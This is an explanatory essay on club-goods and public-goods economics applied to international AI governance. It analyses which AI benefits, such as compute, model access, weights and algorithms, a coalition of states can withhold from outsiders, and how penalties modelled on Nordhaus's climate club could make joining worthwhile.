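# Club goods and AI: which benefits a coalition of states can withhold from outsiders

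## Public goods, club goods and why coalitions need something to withhold

A club good is one that members of a group can share and withhold from everyone else. A private swimming club's pool is the standard example. Economists developed the theory in the 1960s to explain how people jointly pay for things that few of them would buy alone. Scholars of international politics have since used it to ask why a state would join a costly agreement when it could enjoy the results from outside.

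Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question. Suppose several states form a coalition, meaning that they accept common rules on how companies build, test and release the most capable AI systems. Members spend money and time following the rules. If the rules work, they make a serious accident or misuse less likely, which also benefits outsiders, meaning governments that have not joined and the companies and people under their jurisdiction. An outside government therefore has a good reason not to join. To change its mind, the members need to offer something that it wants and cannot get without joining.

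### Four kinds of goods

Economists sort goods by two properties, excludability and rivalry. Excludability is how far a supplier can keep someone who has not joined or paid from using a good, and at what cost. Rivalry is how much one party's use reduces what is left for others. Combining these properties gives four kinds of goods.

| | Easy to exclude outsiders | Hard to exclude outsiders |
|---|---|---|
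| **One party's use leaves less for others** | Private good: a sandwich | Common-pool resource: fish in the open sea |
| **Many can use it at once, at least until it gets crowded** | Club good: a members' swimming pool | Public good: national defence |

Scholars took more than twenty years to fill in the table. Paul Samuelson began the modern theory in 1954 with a paper that defined "collective consumption goods" by their lack of rivalry. One person's consumption of such a good causes "no subtractions from any other individual's consumption", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*. James Buchanan added club goods in 1965 in "An Economic Theory of Clubs". Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage water, forests and policing, filled the last cell in 1977 with common-pool resources. Cole and McGinnis, in *Elinor Ostrom and the Bloomington School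 of Political Economy*, give the fishery as the clearest case. Nobody owns a fish until it is in the net, so every fisher has a reason to take more.

For a coalition, whether a good can be withheld matters more than whether one user's consumption leaves less for others, and the economist Mancur Olson defined public goods by the first property alone. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson 1965) calls a good public for a group if, once anyone in the group consumes it, nobody can feasibly withhold it from the rest. Exclusion may be physically possible but still not feasible, because it would cost more than it is worth. The definition also depends on the group. A parade is a public good for people who live in tall buildings along the route, but a private good for those who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands.

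Few real goods fit neatly into one cell. Another car on an empty road slows nobody, but a jammed road has no room for another car until one leaves, as the Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) observes. Economists therefore disagree about how prone to crowding a good must be to count as a club good. Some would not count a television channel that any number of subscribers can watch without loss. The broader definition, which covers goods that get crowded and goods that never do, suits AI better because a coalition might share both kinds.

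James Buchanan thought physical exclusion was possible "in almost all imaginable cases", including lighthouses and vaccines, provided that property law was flexible enough (quoted in Marciano 2021, *James Buchanan*). That condition is hard to meet between states, because property law depends on a court that can enforce it against the person excluded, and a coalition has no court with power over outsiders.

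### Buchanan's model of a club

In the swimming pool example, the members have to decide how big a pool to build and how many people to admit, and each decision depends on the other.

Let *N* be the number of members, *X* the size of the pool and *C(X)* its cost. If the members split the cost equally, each pays *C(X)/N*. Let *b(X, N)* be what the use of the pool is worth to one member, in money. It rises with the size of the pool. With membership it may rise at first, since some company is pleasant, but past some point it falls, because each new swimmer gets in the way of the others. Economists call this loss congestion. What a member gains on balance is

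$$b(X,N)-\frac{C(X)}{N}$$

and the club wants to make this as large as it can.

New members save the old ones money, but by less and less. If the pool costs $120,000, the fourth member cuts everyone's share from $40,000 to $30,000. The fortieth cuts it from about $3,077 to $3,000. Crowding usually runs the other way, with the late arrivals doing the most harm. For a pool of a given size, the best membership is the point where the two effects cancel:

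$$\frac{C(X)}{N^{2}}=-\frac{\partial b}{\partial N}$$

The left side is the amount that one more member saves each existing member, and the right side is the enjoyment that each existing member loses to the extra crowding. The club should admit people until the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by *N* shows that, at the best size, the newcomer's fee equals the total loss from crowding that the newcomer imposes on everyone.

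The best pool for a given membership follows a similar rule:

$$N\,\frac{\partial b}{\partial X}=C'(X)$$

The members should enlarge the pool until the cost of an extra metre equals its combined value to all of them. This is Samuelson's condition for a public good, applied only to the club's members. The club has to choose the size of the pool and the number of members together, since a bigger pool has room for more people and a larger membership can afford to build more.

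Assuming equal shares simplifies the algebra, but Buchanan allowed shares to differ and thought each member should pay according to what the club was worth to them. A club also depends on keeping non-payers out, because people who expect to swim for free will not agree to share the cost. Buchanan therefore called the theory of clubs "a theory of optimal exclusion, as well as one of inclusion".

Two features of the model need care when the members are states. If a good never gets crowded, the right-hand side of the membership condition is zero and there is no best size, because every extra member who pays something leaves the others better off. The only purpose of exclusion is then to make people pay. The standard version of the model also assumes that anyone who does not fit into one club can join another just like it, so being left out does no lasting harm. A coalition on AI cannot treat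 outsiders so lightly, because what they do with the technology is a large part of its concern.

### Free-riding among six states

Free-riding is enjoying the results of others' effort without contributing. A small invented example shows how it can defeat a measure that everyone wants.

Six states each decide whether to pay for a programme that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities before release. The programme costs a state 10. Each programme lowers the risk of an accident that would cross borders, which is worth 4 to each of the six states, including the one that pays. One programme therefore produces total benefits of 24. If all six pay, each receives 6 × 4 = 24, spends 10 and comes out 14 ahead. If nobody pays, every state stays at zero.

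Now take the position of one government that is making up its mind.

| How many of the other five pay | Its result if it pays | Its result if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 8 |
| All five | 14 | 20 |

Whatever the others do, the government is better off by 6 if it does not pay, because it saves the programme's cost of 10 and loses only the 4 that its own spending would return to it. The same is true for all six governments. If none of them pays, they all end at zero, although each would prefer that everyone paid and none is mistaken about the danger. Olson argued that the members of a large group can agree completely about the common good and how to reach it, and still not provide it.

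A sensible government might still pay if its refusal would lead the others to refuse too. Olson thought this reasoning failed in a large group, where one missing contribution has no noticeable effect. But six governments do notice what the others contribute, and each can make its own payment depend on theirs. Buchanan also expected people in small groups to cooperate fairly often. He disagreed here with Samuelson, who held that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" about how much a shared good is worth to them. Olson called a group like this one "intermediate" because no member gains enough to pay for the good alone, but each can see what the others are doing. Such a group may or may not provide the good. Most imaginable coalitions on AI would be about this size, so the theory doesn't firmly predict whether they would succeed.

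The result also changes if one member has much more at stake. Suppose one state would gain 12 from its own programme, perhaps because it is home to most of the relevant companies. It will pay 10 even if nobody else does, and the other five will benefit without paying. Olson observed that in small groups the small tend to exploit the great, and suggested that this could help explain why large countries bear a disproportionate share of the burden in the United Nations and NATO. Even then, the group usually gets less of the good than it would like, because the large member stops spending once spending more would cost it more than it gains.

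Within a country, governments usually overcome free riding by compelling people to contribute. Olson noted that no major state in modern history has been able to fund itself through voluntary contributions, even with patriotism to draw on, and all of them levy taxes. There is no authority above states that can tax them.

### Two meanings of "club"

Olson's other remedy was a selective incentive, a reward that goes only to those who contribute or a punishment that falls only on those who do not. If the states that pay in the example also receive a benefit worth 7 that they can withhold from the rest, each state does better by 1 when it pays, whatever the others do, and the testing programmes go ahead. A benefit worth 5 would still leave each state better off not paying. Olson set a higher threshold, the member's full share of the cost, because a member of a very large group gets back almost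 nothing from its own payment.

An outsider's incentive to join depends on how much more the coalition's good is worth than the best substitute the outsider can get without joining. If it can buy a substitute worth 3 elsewhere, a benefit of 7 gives it an incentive of only 4, which is again too little.

Writers on AI governance use the word "club" both for Buchanan's clubs and for coalitions that rely on selective incentives, but the two work differently. Buchanan's club exists to share an excludable good, and its members have no interest in what outsiders do. A coalition that relies on selective incentives exists to produce a public good, and it uses excludable benefits to recruit and keep members. Olson explained large lobbies this way. Their political victories help members and non-members alike, so members must be paying dues for some other reason, and the lobbies' political strength is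 a by-product of the other things they do for members. The economist William Nordhaus's climate club, whose members would cut emissions and put a tariff on imports from everyone else, is a coalition of this second type. So are most proposals for AI, where the public good is a lower risk of disaster and the excludable benefits are things like chips or access to the best models.

Buchanan's club stops admitting people when crowding outweighs the saving from sharing costs. A coalition that produces safety, by contrast, usually wants more members, because each one that follows the rules makes everybody a little safer. But the benefit it offers to attract them may well get crowded, and then each admission leaves less to offer the next state. The coalition can end up with little to offer states whose compliance it still wants.

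A coalition also has to worry about other suppliers. Olson observed that a cartel needs nearly every seller in the market to take part, since one firm that stays out can expand its sales until it has taken all the gains. A coalition that withholds a good from outsiders has much the same problem, because a single capable supplier outside the coalition, or a member that cheats, can sell the outsider what the others refuse to. And because nearly every supplier has to take part, each can demand a lot in return for cooperating.

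Selective incentives can also be negative. Members can penalize states for not joining, for example with a tariff or by refusing to sell them chips. Whether a benefit kept for members counts as a reward or a penalty depends largely on what the outsider had before. A state that loses a supply it used to buy freely will see this as punishment, even if members call it something else.

### What an AI coalition has to offer

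Compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that modern AI models run on, which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers first need compute to train a model. They run large amounts of text, images or other data through it and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, step by step until its output improves. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. After training, each answer the model gives takes a little more compute.

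Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access. Customers send requests over the internet and receive the model's answers, and the provider can close the account of any customer it does not want. Cloud companies rent out compute in a similar way, so a firm can train or run a model without owning chips.

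The main legal tool for withholding these things from foreigners is the export control, a requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to certain countries or people. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most of the controls that affect AI. Its chip rules rely heavily on total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

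These things fall into different cells of the table. A chip is a private good, since two data centres cannot both install the same one. It can still serve as an inducement, because Olson expected large voluntary organisations to attract members with ordinary private goods. Access to a model through its provider's servers comes closest to Buchanan's pool, because many customers can use the same model until the servers are full, and the provider decides who gets access. A model's weights do not wear out or get crowded, however many people copy them. While the developer keeps them secret, it can choose who benefits. If it publishes them, or if someone steals and posts them, they become in practice a public good, open to any outsider with the chips to run them. A method for making models safer is a public good once it is published.

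## How to test whether an AI benefit can be withheld

The four-cell table gives a coalition only a first guess about what it can withhold. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom stressed that excludability and rivalry both vary by degree (cited in Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, 2026). With enough effort, a supplier can keep almost anything from somebody, so a coalition has to ask how well a refusal would work against a particular outsider and how long it would last.

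### Five questions

Five questions, taken in this order, supply most of the answer.

1. Who holds the power to exclude, a state or a company?
2. Can the holder tell members from outsiders accurately?
3. What does refusal cost those who refuse?
4. Can the holder take the benefit back after giving it?
5. How good is the outsider's best substitute, and how soon can the outsider have it?

Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it (Sastry, Heim and colleagues 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The holder is usually a company, and only a government with jurisdiction over the company can order it to refuse foreigners. Without such an order, a company refuses users when doing so is profitable. In Zhang and Zhang's model of the AI market (2026, *Beyond Private or Public*), a firm restricts access until the extra profit today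 equals what it gives up in future users, technology and reputation. That calculation leaves out the coalition's interests, so the firm may well publish something that the coalition wants to withhold.

A benefit is also easier to withhold when fewer companies can supply it. Suppose five firms could each supply an outsider, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Sastry and colleagues therefore emphasize how few firms make advanced chips. When they wrote, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

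The holder still has to recognise outsiders, who may apply through a subsidiary or reseller in a member state. If a cloud company has 10,000 customers, 100 of them outsiders posing as members, a check that catches 90% of the outsiders and wrongly flags 2% of the members will block 90 outsiders and 198 members. To block fewer members, the company can loosen the check, which lets more outsiders through, or pay for a second review of everyone it flags.

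Refusing a customer usually means losing a sale, and the size of the loss depends on rivalry, meaning whether serving one customer leaves less for others. When chips are scarce, a seller who turns away an outsider can sell the same chip to a member and loses little. When a model has spare capacity, one more subscriber costs almost nothing to serve, so a provider that refuses one loses nearly the whole fee in profit. Withholding a safety tool can also add to the risk that members joined the coalition to reduce. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that states may keep such tools private to protect a technological lead, although sharing them would make AI safer for everyone.

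Some benefits flow continuously, so the holder can stop them at any time. A cloud company can close a customer's account, for example, and hackers who break into its machines lose access once the company notices and removes them. A chip that has left the country is much harder to recover, although it does go out of date. Information can't be recovered once it has been copied, because deleting a paper doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Sastry and colleagues call this the "copy problem". These differences affect whether states comply after joining, as well as whether they join. A state that rents computing time has to keep following the rules to retain access, while a state that already has a copy of an algorithm can break the rules and keep it.

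The outsider's substitute may be a rival supplier's product, an older version or its own work. For frontier models the obvious candidate is an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Estimates of how far these trail the best closed models depend on the measure used. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI had found that the lag had averaged four months since January on an index that combines many tests. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose data developers cannot see. Developers can tune their models to public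 tests, deliberately or not, so the private ones are probably the better guide to what an outsider would miss.

### Estimating what an outsider loses

Let *V* be the value of the good to the outsider and *S* the value of its best substitute, in both cases after paying for it. Let *p* be the chance that exclusion works. If it works, the outsider makes do with *S*. If it fails, the outsider gets *V* anyway. On average the outsider receives *pS* + (1 − *p*)*V*, which falls short of *V* by

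$$L=p\,(V-S)$$

Take again a benefit worth 7 and a substitute worth 3. If exclusion always works, the outsider loses 4. If the outsider has a one-in-four chance of getting the benefit without joining, its expected loss falls to 3. The benefit gives it a reason to join only if this loss, *L*, is greater than what it would give up by joining.

For a good that comes in many units, such as chips, *p* can stand for the share of the wanted supply that the coalition blocks. The formula also treats evasion as free, which it rarely is. If evading the refusal costs the outsider *k*, for example in smugglers' fees, its loss rises by (1 − *p*)*k*, so a control that often fails can still be expensive for the outsider.

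The value of *p* depends on the holder's power to exclude outsiders, how accurately it can identify them, and how much it loses by refusing them. It also depends on whether the holder can take the benefit back, because a holder that can cut off supply can correct its mistakes.

The coalition's position mostly weakens over time. *p* falls as outsiders find intermediaries, new suppliers appear and companies become less willing to lose sales. If the benefit is information, *p* drops almost to zero once someone publishes it. *V* falls as a good ages, so the members have to keep improving what they offer. *S* rises as the outsider develops its own supply. Refusal can speed this up, because a government that cannot buy chips has more reason to pay for a domestic industry. Sastry and colleagues list this kind of decoupling among the risks of governing AI through compute.

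The economist Li Gan offers a way to think about how fast *S* rises. In the model that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out, a country that is behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, by which it picks up what the leader has already learned. With *F* for the leader's capability, *F*<sub>B</sub> for the follower's and *R* for the progress from the follower's own research, the follower's progress while it is behind is

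$$\frac{dF_B}{dt}=R+\delta\,(F-F_B)$$

Diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the remaining gap each month. In Gan's illustration, *δ* is about 0.11, the follower starts six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because less remains to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Gan fitted these numbers to a scenario, so they are not forecasts for any real country, but they illustrate why a coalition might care about both chips and secrecy. Refusing chips lowers *R* and keeping research secret lowers *δ*, but *S* can keep rising through whichever channel remains open.

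### An hour on a chip and a published algorithm

The test gives very different results for an hour on an AI chip and for a training algorithm that its inventors have published.

| | An hour on an AI chip | A published training algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can exclude?** | The chip's owner, perhaps on a government's orders | Nobody, in practice |
| **Can they recognise outsiders?** | Fairly well, by checking customers | No, since readers need not identify themselves |
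| **What does refusal cost?** | Little if another customer is waiting, otherwise the rental fee | The cost of suppressing every copy, everywhere |
| **Can they take it back?** | Yes, by refusing the next hour | No |
| **What is the substitute?** | An older chip, or one from an outside supplier | An identical copy |

Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of compute as high and that of algorithms as low, with data, talent and trained models in the middle. Compute is also rival, because a chip can carry out only so many operations per second, while any number of people can use the same algorithm. An algorithm's owner can keep it secret, but once it is published, governments have to restrict access through intellectual property law, contracts and criminal law, which work badly across borders. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.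 Such laws may also hold back people who obey them while doing little to stop people who don't.

As an invented example, suppose an hour on a new chip is worth $10 to an outside company after rent, an hour on the best chip it can get elsewhere is worth $6, and exclusion works four times in five (*p* = 0.8). The company loses an average of 0.8 × (10 − 6) = $3.20 for each hour it wanted. A year later, the outside supplier's chip is worth $8 an hour and resellers have cut *p* to 0.5, so the loss is 0.5 × (10 − 8) = $1. The coalition has lost more than two thirds of its leverage, although its chip is as good as before. For the algorithm, *p* is practically zero from the start, so the outsider would lose almost nothing if the coalition tried to withhold it, however valuable it is.

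Chips and algorithms also affect each other. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that if better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less compute, governments may no longer be able to monitor all the compute that matters. But researchers need compute to invent and test algorithms, so restricting chips may also slow algorithmic progress. If a published algorithm doubles the work done by every chip, an outsider can reach a fixed goal with older hardware and has less need for the withheld chips. An outsider trying to keep pace with the frontier gains less, because the members' chips also do twice as much.

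### Why earlier classifications disagree

Writers who have classified AI goods agree that compute is easy to withhold. They disagree about models and knowledge, partly because their classifications had different purposes.

*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021), a research review, holds that individual and group interests are typically easy to align when a good is excludable and non-rivalrous. By that standard, chips are a second-best inducement: a coalition can easily withhold them from outsiders, but a chip promised to one member is unavailable to another.

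Blomquist and colleagues examined whether AI safety is a global public good. They class compute, research funding and specialised talent as rivalrous and excludable, and the knowledge that safety research produces as largely public. But the expertise needed to apply safety practices may be "temporarily excludable", and some safety methods also make models more capable, which gives states a reason to hide them. The same finding can therefore be a state secret one year and common knowledge the next, so a classification without a date will be wrong for part of that time.

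Zhang and Zhang treat large language models as "quasi-public goods" and score how public each one is from 0 to 1, using the simple average of non-rivalry, non-excludability and net benefit to third parties. Meta's Llama scores highest (0.767), followed by Alibaba's Qwen (0.633), Claude (0.537), Gemini (0.520) and ChatGPT (0.383). They find that OpenAI's models became less public over time, falling from 0.86 for GPT-2 in 2019 to 0.37 for GPT-4 in 2023.

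The combined score is a poor guide to what a coalition can withhold. Qwen gets the maximum 1.00 for non-excludability and Llama gets 0.75, yet Qwen ranks lower overall because the index rates it as far more crowded. Crowding on a company's servers doesn't stop an outsider from running a downloaded copy. The non-excludability score, which is 0.30 for all three closed models, is more useful, but it counts prices and free tiers as well as licences. A subscription fee keeps out some individuals but hardly any governments, and a provider with a generous free tier can still block a whole country.

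*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats excludability as partly a result of governance. Garrido-Merchán studies how communities could manage data, compute, models, shared knowledge and energy in common. He describes released weights as non-rival, and the developer's choice between a remote service, restricted weights and open weights as an act of governance. Even a free resource needs upkeep; for example, a benchmark becomes contaminated if nobody maintains it. He can therefore call something a commons that Blomquist and colleagues would call a public good, even when they agree on whether an outsider can obtain it.

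### One model in two forms

Kouper, Jolley and colleagues (2025) write in *Collective Action and Public Participation in AI*, "Depending on its context, AI can function as a club, private, or public good." Kimi K3.1 Pro changed class in less than two weeks. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot launched it on 23 October 2026 as a remote service only. Customers paid $2 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent and $10 per million received. At that stage the model was a club good, because Moonshot could refuse any customer or close an account. Moonshot released the full weights by 4 November, as it had promised. After that, it could still close accounts on its own servers, but it could not stop anyone who had a copy from running the model elsewhere.

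Not everyone can run the released model. Moonshot's Kimi site describes it as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill about three terabytes of memory, around a hundred times what a well-equipped laptop has. An outsider without suitable chips has to rent them from a cloud company, which can refuse.

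## How a penalty on outsiders can make joining pay

A coalition can refuse an outsider something it badly wants and still fail to recruit it, because following the coalition's rules may be worse for the outsider than going without. Climate economists have long studied and quantified this trade-off. Their best-known design is Nordhaus's climate club, which puts a tariff on outsiders. Proposals for AI keep its structure but replace the tariff with a refusal to supply chips and other inputs, which changes who pays for the penalty and how long it lasts.

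### Nordhaus's climate club

Governments can free-ride on one another's emission cuts. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, showed how far this pulls them away from the best policy. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does damage worth *γ* to the whole world, and country *i* has a share *θ*<sub>i</sub> of world output and suffers the same share of the damage. Acting alone, its government would charge polluters only *θ*<sub>i</sub>*γ* per ton. If *γ* is $25, a country with a tenth of world output would charge $2.50. The average carbon price, weighted by the size of each economy, is then

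$$\bar{\tau}=\gamma\sum_i\theta_i^2$$

For ten equal countries the sum is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so they would charge a tenth of the efficient price. Nordhaus put the figure at about 12% for the world's actual economies.

A treaty without penalties does only slightly better. Two countries both gain if each agrees to count the damage its emissions do to the other. But each new member raises the carbon price the group should charge, which increases what a member saves by leaving while the others stay. Nordhaus calculates that coalitions of identical countries can last only with two or three members. Ten such countries would form pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level. When he simulated the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, with its original members and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time.

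In Nordhaus's club, members adopt a common minimum carbon price, through either a tax or tradable permits, and each charges the same percentage tariff on all imports from nonmembers, regardless of their carbon content. Nordhaus also considered a duty on the carbon content of imports, but it would miss most emissions. For example, American coal plants emit a great deal of carbon, but the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so the duty would barely affect those emissions. The uniform tariff makes it expensive for a country to stay out of the club.

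The tariff can also benefit the members that impose it. A large importer usually gains from a small tariff because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep selling to it. Many other sanctions "penalize the penalizer", as Nordhaus put it. If Europe restricts Russian energy companies, for instance, Europeans are likely to pay more for energy.

Nordhaus analyzed the US decision whether to join at a carbon price of $25, assuming every other high-income country had already joined. The table gives the net benefit to the United States in billions of dollars a year.

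| | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tariff** | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| **4% tariff** | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The tariff shifts the balance toward joining by more than $52 billion. The United States would lose $15.6 billion by facing the members' tariffs if it stayed out, and would gain $36.7 billion by charging tariffs to the remaining outsiders if it joined. That gain shrinks as other countries join. The last country to decide would have no outsiders left to charge, so joining would only spare it the loss from the members' tariffs. Nordhaus estimated that the United States would lose $10 billion a year as the sole outsider facing a 2% tariff.

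To find out which clubs would be stable, he modeled 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. For each combination, a computer tried random changes in membership until it could find no group that would gain by joining or leaving.

| Carbon price per ton | Result |
|---|---|
| **Any of the four, without a tariff** | No region joins |
| **$12.50 or $25** | Every region joins at tariffs of about 2% or more |
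| **$50** | The club achieves over 90% of the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| **$100** | Some regions stay out even at 10%, the highest tariff that Nordhaus tried |

An AI coalition should worry about the failure at $100. The cost of cutting emissions climbs steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing a given tariff stays the same, so past some point governments prefer to accept the tariff. At mid-range tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 one. Similarly, an AI coalition that tightens its rules without strengthening its penalty could end up with less safety than before. Costs also differ between countries. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joined 88% of the time, while South Africa, whose economy emits much more carbon for its size, joined 45% of the time.

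All these results assume that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and prohibit retaliation, and he warned that such a scheme could endanger open trade. He offered his numbers as an extended example, not a treaty proposal.

### Later tests of the club

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, model a club of countries and regions in which outsiders can retaliate. Of the 19 in the model, a core group commits to the club first, and the rest then decide whether to join. Members trade freely among themselves and set whatever trade taxes on outsiders best suit their own economies, and outsiders do the same to members. Even with this retaliation, the club achieves between 33% and 68% of the carbon reduction that an ideal worldwide carbon price would bring, depending on which of them form the core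 group.

They compared the club with a policy in which each government taxes the carbon in its imports and asks nothing of the exporter's government. Even the best possible border taxes cut world emissions by only 1.3% beyond what self-interested domestic carbon taxes would achieve. Full cooperation would cut them by a further 37.6%, so the border taxes delivered 3.4% of the available improvement. An exporter cannot lower its border tax by cutting its own emissions, because the tax depends on its industry's average, and the tax does not apply to goods that never cross a border.

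Trade taxes did far more good as a threat that a government could escape by changing its policy. Similarly, a ban on selling chips to a country may slow its AI companies, but it gives the government a reason to adopt safety rules only if the ban ends when the country joins the coalition.

The results depended heavily on the founding members. If the European Union and the United States founded the club, every other country would join at a carbon price of up to $53, and world emissions would fall by 18.6%. If China were also a founder, the price could rise to $89 and the reduction to 28%. Every country joins at these prices, so the members never have to impose the penalties. However, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour assumed that leaving the club damages a country's reputation, and that the damage increases with the size of the club, which makes countries less likely to leave large clubs.

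A group that large may be impossible to form. *Advancing Global Carbon Abatement with a Two-Tier Climate Club* (Iverson, 2022) proposes that a few large economies set a high carbon price for themselves and require all other countries to charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. The large economies set this fraction, called the match rate, just low enough that the other countries comply without starting a trade war.

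Matching gives the leaders a reason to do more themselves. Let *φ* be their share of world emissions and *α* the match rate. If all countries are equally carbon-intensive and face the same costs of cutting emissions, each ton that the leaders cut lowers world emissions by

$$1+\alpha\,\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}$$

tons. For leaders with 30% of emissions and a match rate of 43%, the result is about 2, so each ton they cut brings another ton of cuts elsewhere.

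Iverson (2024), in *Tiered Climate Clubs*, estimated that the United States and the EU could get the rest of the world to adopt a carbon price 43% as high as theirs. World emission cuts would then reach 32% of the efficient level, compared with 9% if the two formed an ordinary club that nobody else joined and 7% if every country acted alone. The 43% is based on a rule of thumb, Iverson's assumption that the percentage rises in proportion to the leaders' share of the world economy. The leaders also have to discipline each other to reach 32%. If they do not, perhaps because one of them is "too big to punish", cuts would reach only 16% of the efficient level.

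An AI coalition could ask for full testing and licensing from the few countries whose companies can train frontier models, and for lighter rules from all other countries. Those other countries would give up less by joining, so a weaker penalty could bring them in.

### When a state joins and when members carry out the threat

In Iverson's model a country complies if the required policy leaves it at least as well off as its own preferred policy would after the tariffs. The condition carries over to AI easily. Let *c* be what the coalition's rules cost a state, and *g* the part of the resulting safety that comes back to the state itself. In the earlier example of six states paying for testing programmes, *c* was 10 and *g* was 4. A state joins if its expected loss from staying out is greater than its net cost of complying:

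$$p\,(V-S)>c-g$$

As before, *V* is the value of the withheld good, *S* the value of the best substitute and *p* the chance that exclusion works. The left side should count only the benefits that joining would restore. If members would still refuse chips to a state after it joined because they see it as a rival, that state would gain nothing by accepting the rules. Outsiders therefore have to believe that members will supply those who join as much as they believe that members will refuse those who stay out.

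The threat has its own condition. Suppose an outsider has heard it and stayed out anyway. Refusing to sell now costs the members *m* a year in lost profits and any retaliation. In return, the refusal may reduce the danger from the outsider's AI programme, which is worth *h* to the members. It may also keep other states in line by showing that the coalition means what it says, which is worth *w*. The members carry out the threat only if

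$$h+w>m$$

Under Nordhaus's tariff, *m* is negative as long as nobody retaliates, because the members gain from the tariff itself. A refusal to sell usually has a positive *m*, and a few companies bear most of it while the whole coalition shares *h* and *w*. Those companies therefore have a stronger reason to lobby against the refusal than anyone else has to lobby for it.

An invented example shows how a better substitute can reverse an outsider's decision. Complying with the coalition's rules would cost the outsider $5 billion a year and make it safer by an amount worth $1 billion a year. The members' chips are worth $12 billion a year to it after it has paid for them, and exclusion works four times in five.

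| | Today | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of the members' chips, *V*** | 12 | 12 |
| **Value of the best substitute, *S*** | 5 | 8 |
| **Expected loss from staying out, 0.8 × (*V* − *S*)** | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| **Net cost of complying, *c* − *g*** | 4 | 4 |
| **Best choice** | Join | Stay out, or leave |

Once the substitute is worth more than 7, the state does better by staying out. Catching more smugglers would not change that, since even perfect enforcement would raise the loss only to 4, which leaves the state indifferent. The members could instead loosen the rules. Cutting the cost of the rules from 5 to 4 would lower the net cost of joining to 3, and joining would again be the better choice. They could also add a tariff that cost the outsider 1 a year, which would raise its total loss to 4.2, just above the original net cost of 4.

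The threat also has to be worth carrying out for the members. Suppose that refusing to sell costs their chip companies 3 in profit. Today, the refusal would reduce the danger to the members by an amount worth 2 and keep a wavering member from leaving, which is worth another 2. The benefits total 4, so the outsider should believe the threat. Three years later, the refusal slows the outsider less and the wavering member can buy the substitute too, so each benefit falls to 1. The members would then lose 3 to gain 2 by carrying out the threat, and by that time it no longer persuades the outsider to join.

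### Tariffs and refusals to sell compared

A tariff reduces what an outsider earns from its exports, whereas a refusal to sell deprives it of something it wants to import.

| | Tariff on the outsider's exports | Refusal to sell it AI inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Who loses revenue?** | The outsider's exporters, while members' governments collect the duty | The members' own suppliers, unless other buyers are waiting |
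| **Can members scale it?** | Yes, to any percentage | Roughly, by limiting the number or quality of what they sell |
| **How does it age?** | Slowly, as exporters find other markets | Old stock loses value, but substitutes improve |
| **Does it slow dangerous AI work?** | Very little | Yes, if the work depends on the inputs |

A threat to withhold chips is most believable during a shortage, when sellers lose little revenue by refusing an outsider because other buyers are waiting. If chips become plentiful, carrying out the threat costs sellers more, and the threat is less believable because the outsider knows this.

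Members can raise a tariff by one percentage point at a time. They can also tighten chip restrictions in steps, by capping the number sold or allowing only slower chips, but this penalty has a ceiling. Even under a total ban, the outsider can't lose more than *V* − *S* plus what it spends trying to get around the ban. A coalition that relies on chips alone therefore can't keep increasing the penalty as its rules get tougher. Nordhaus's club failed at $100 because its penalty didn't keep up with its rules.

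The two penalties also stay effective under different conditions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that states would find it hard to stockpile advanced chips, because each generation goes out of date within years or even months. An outsider that bought heavily before the refusal would still fall behind the frontier. But the refusal works only while the members' chips keep improving faster than the substitutes do. A tariff doesn't require a technological lead, but it works only while the members remain large customers.

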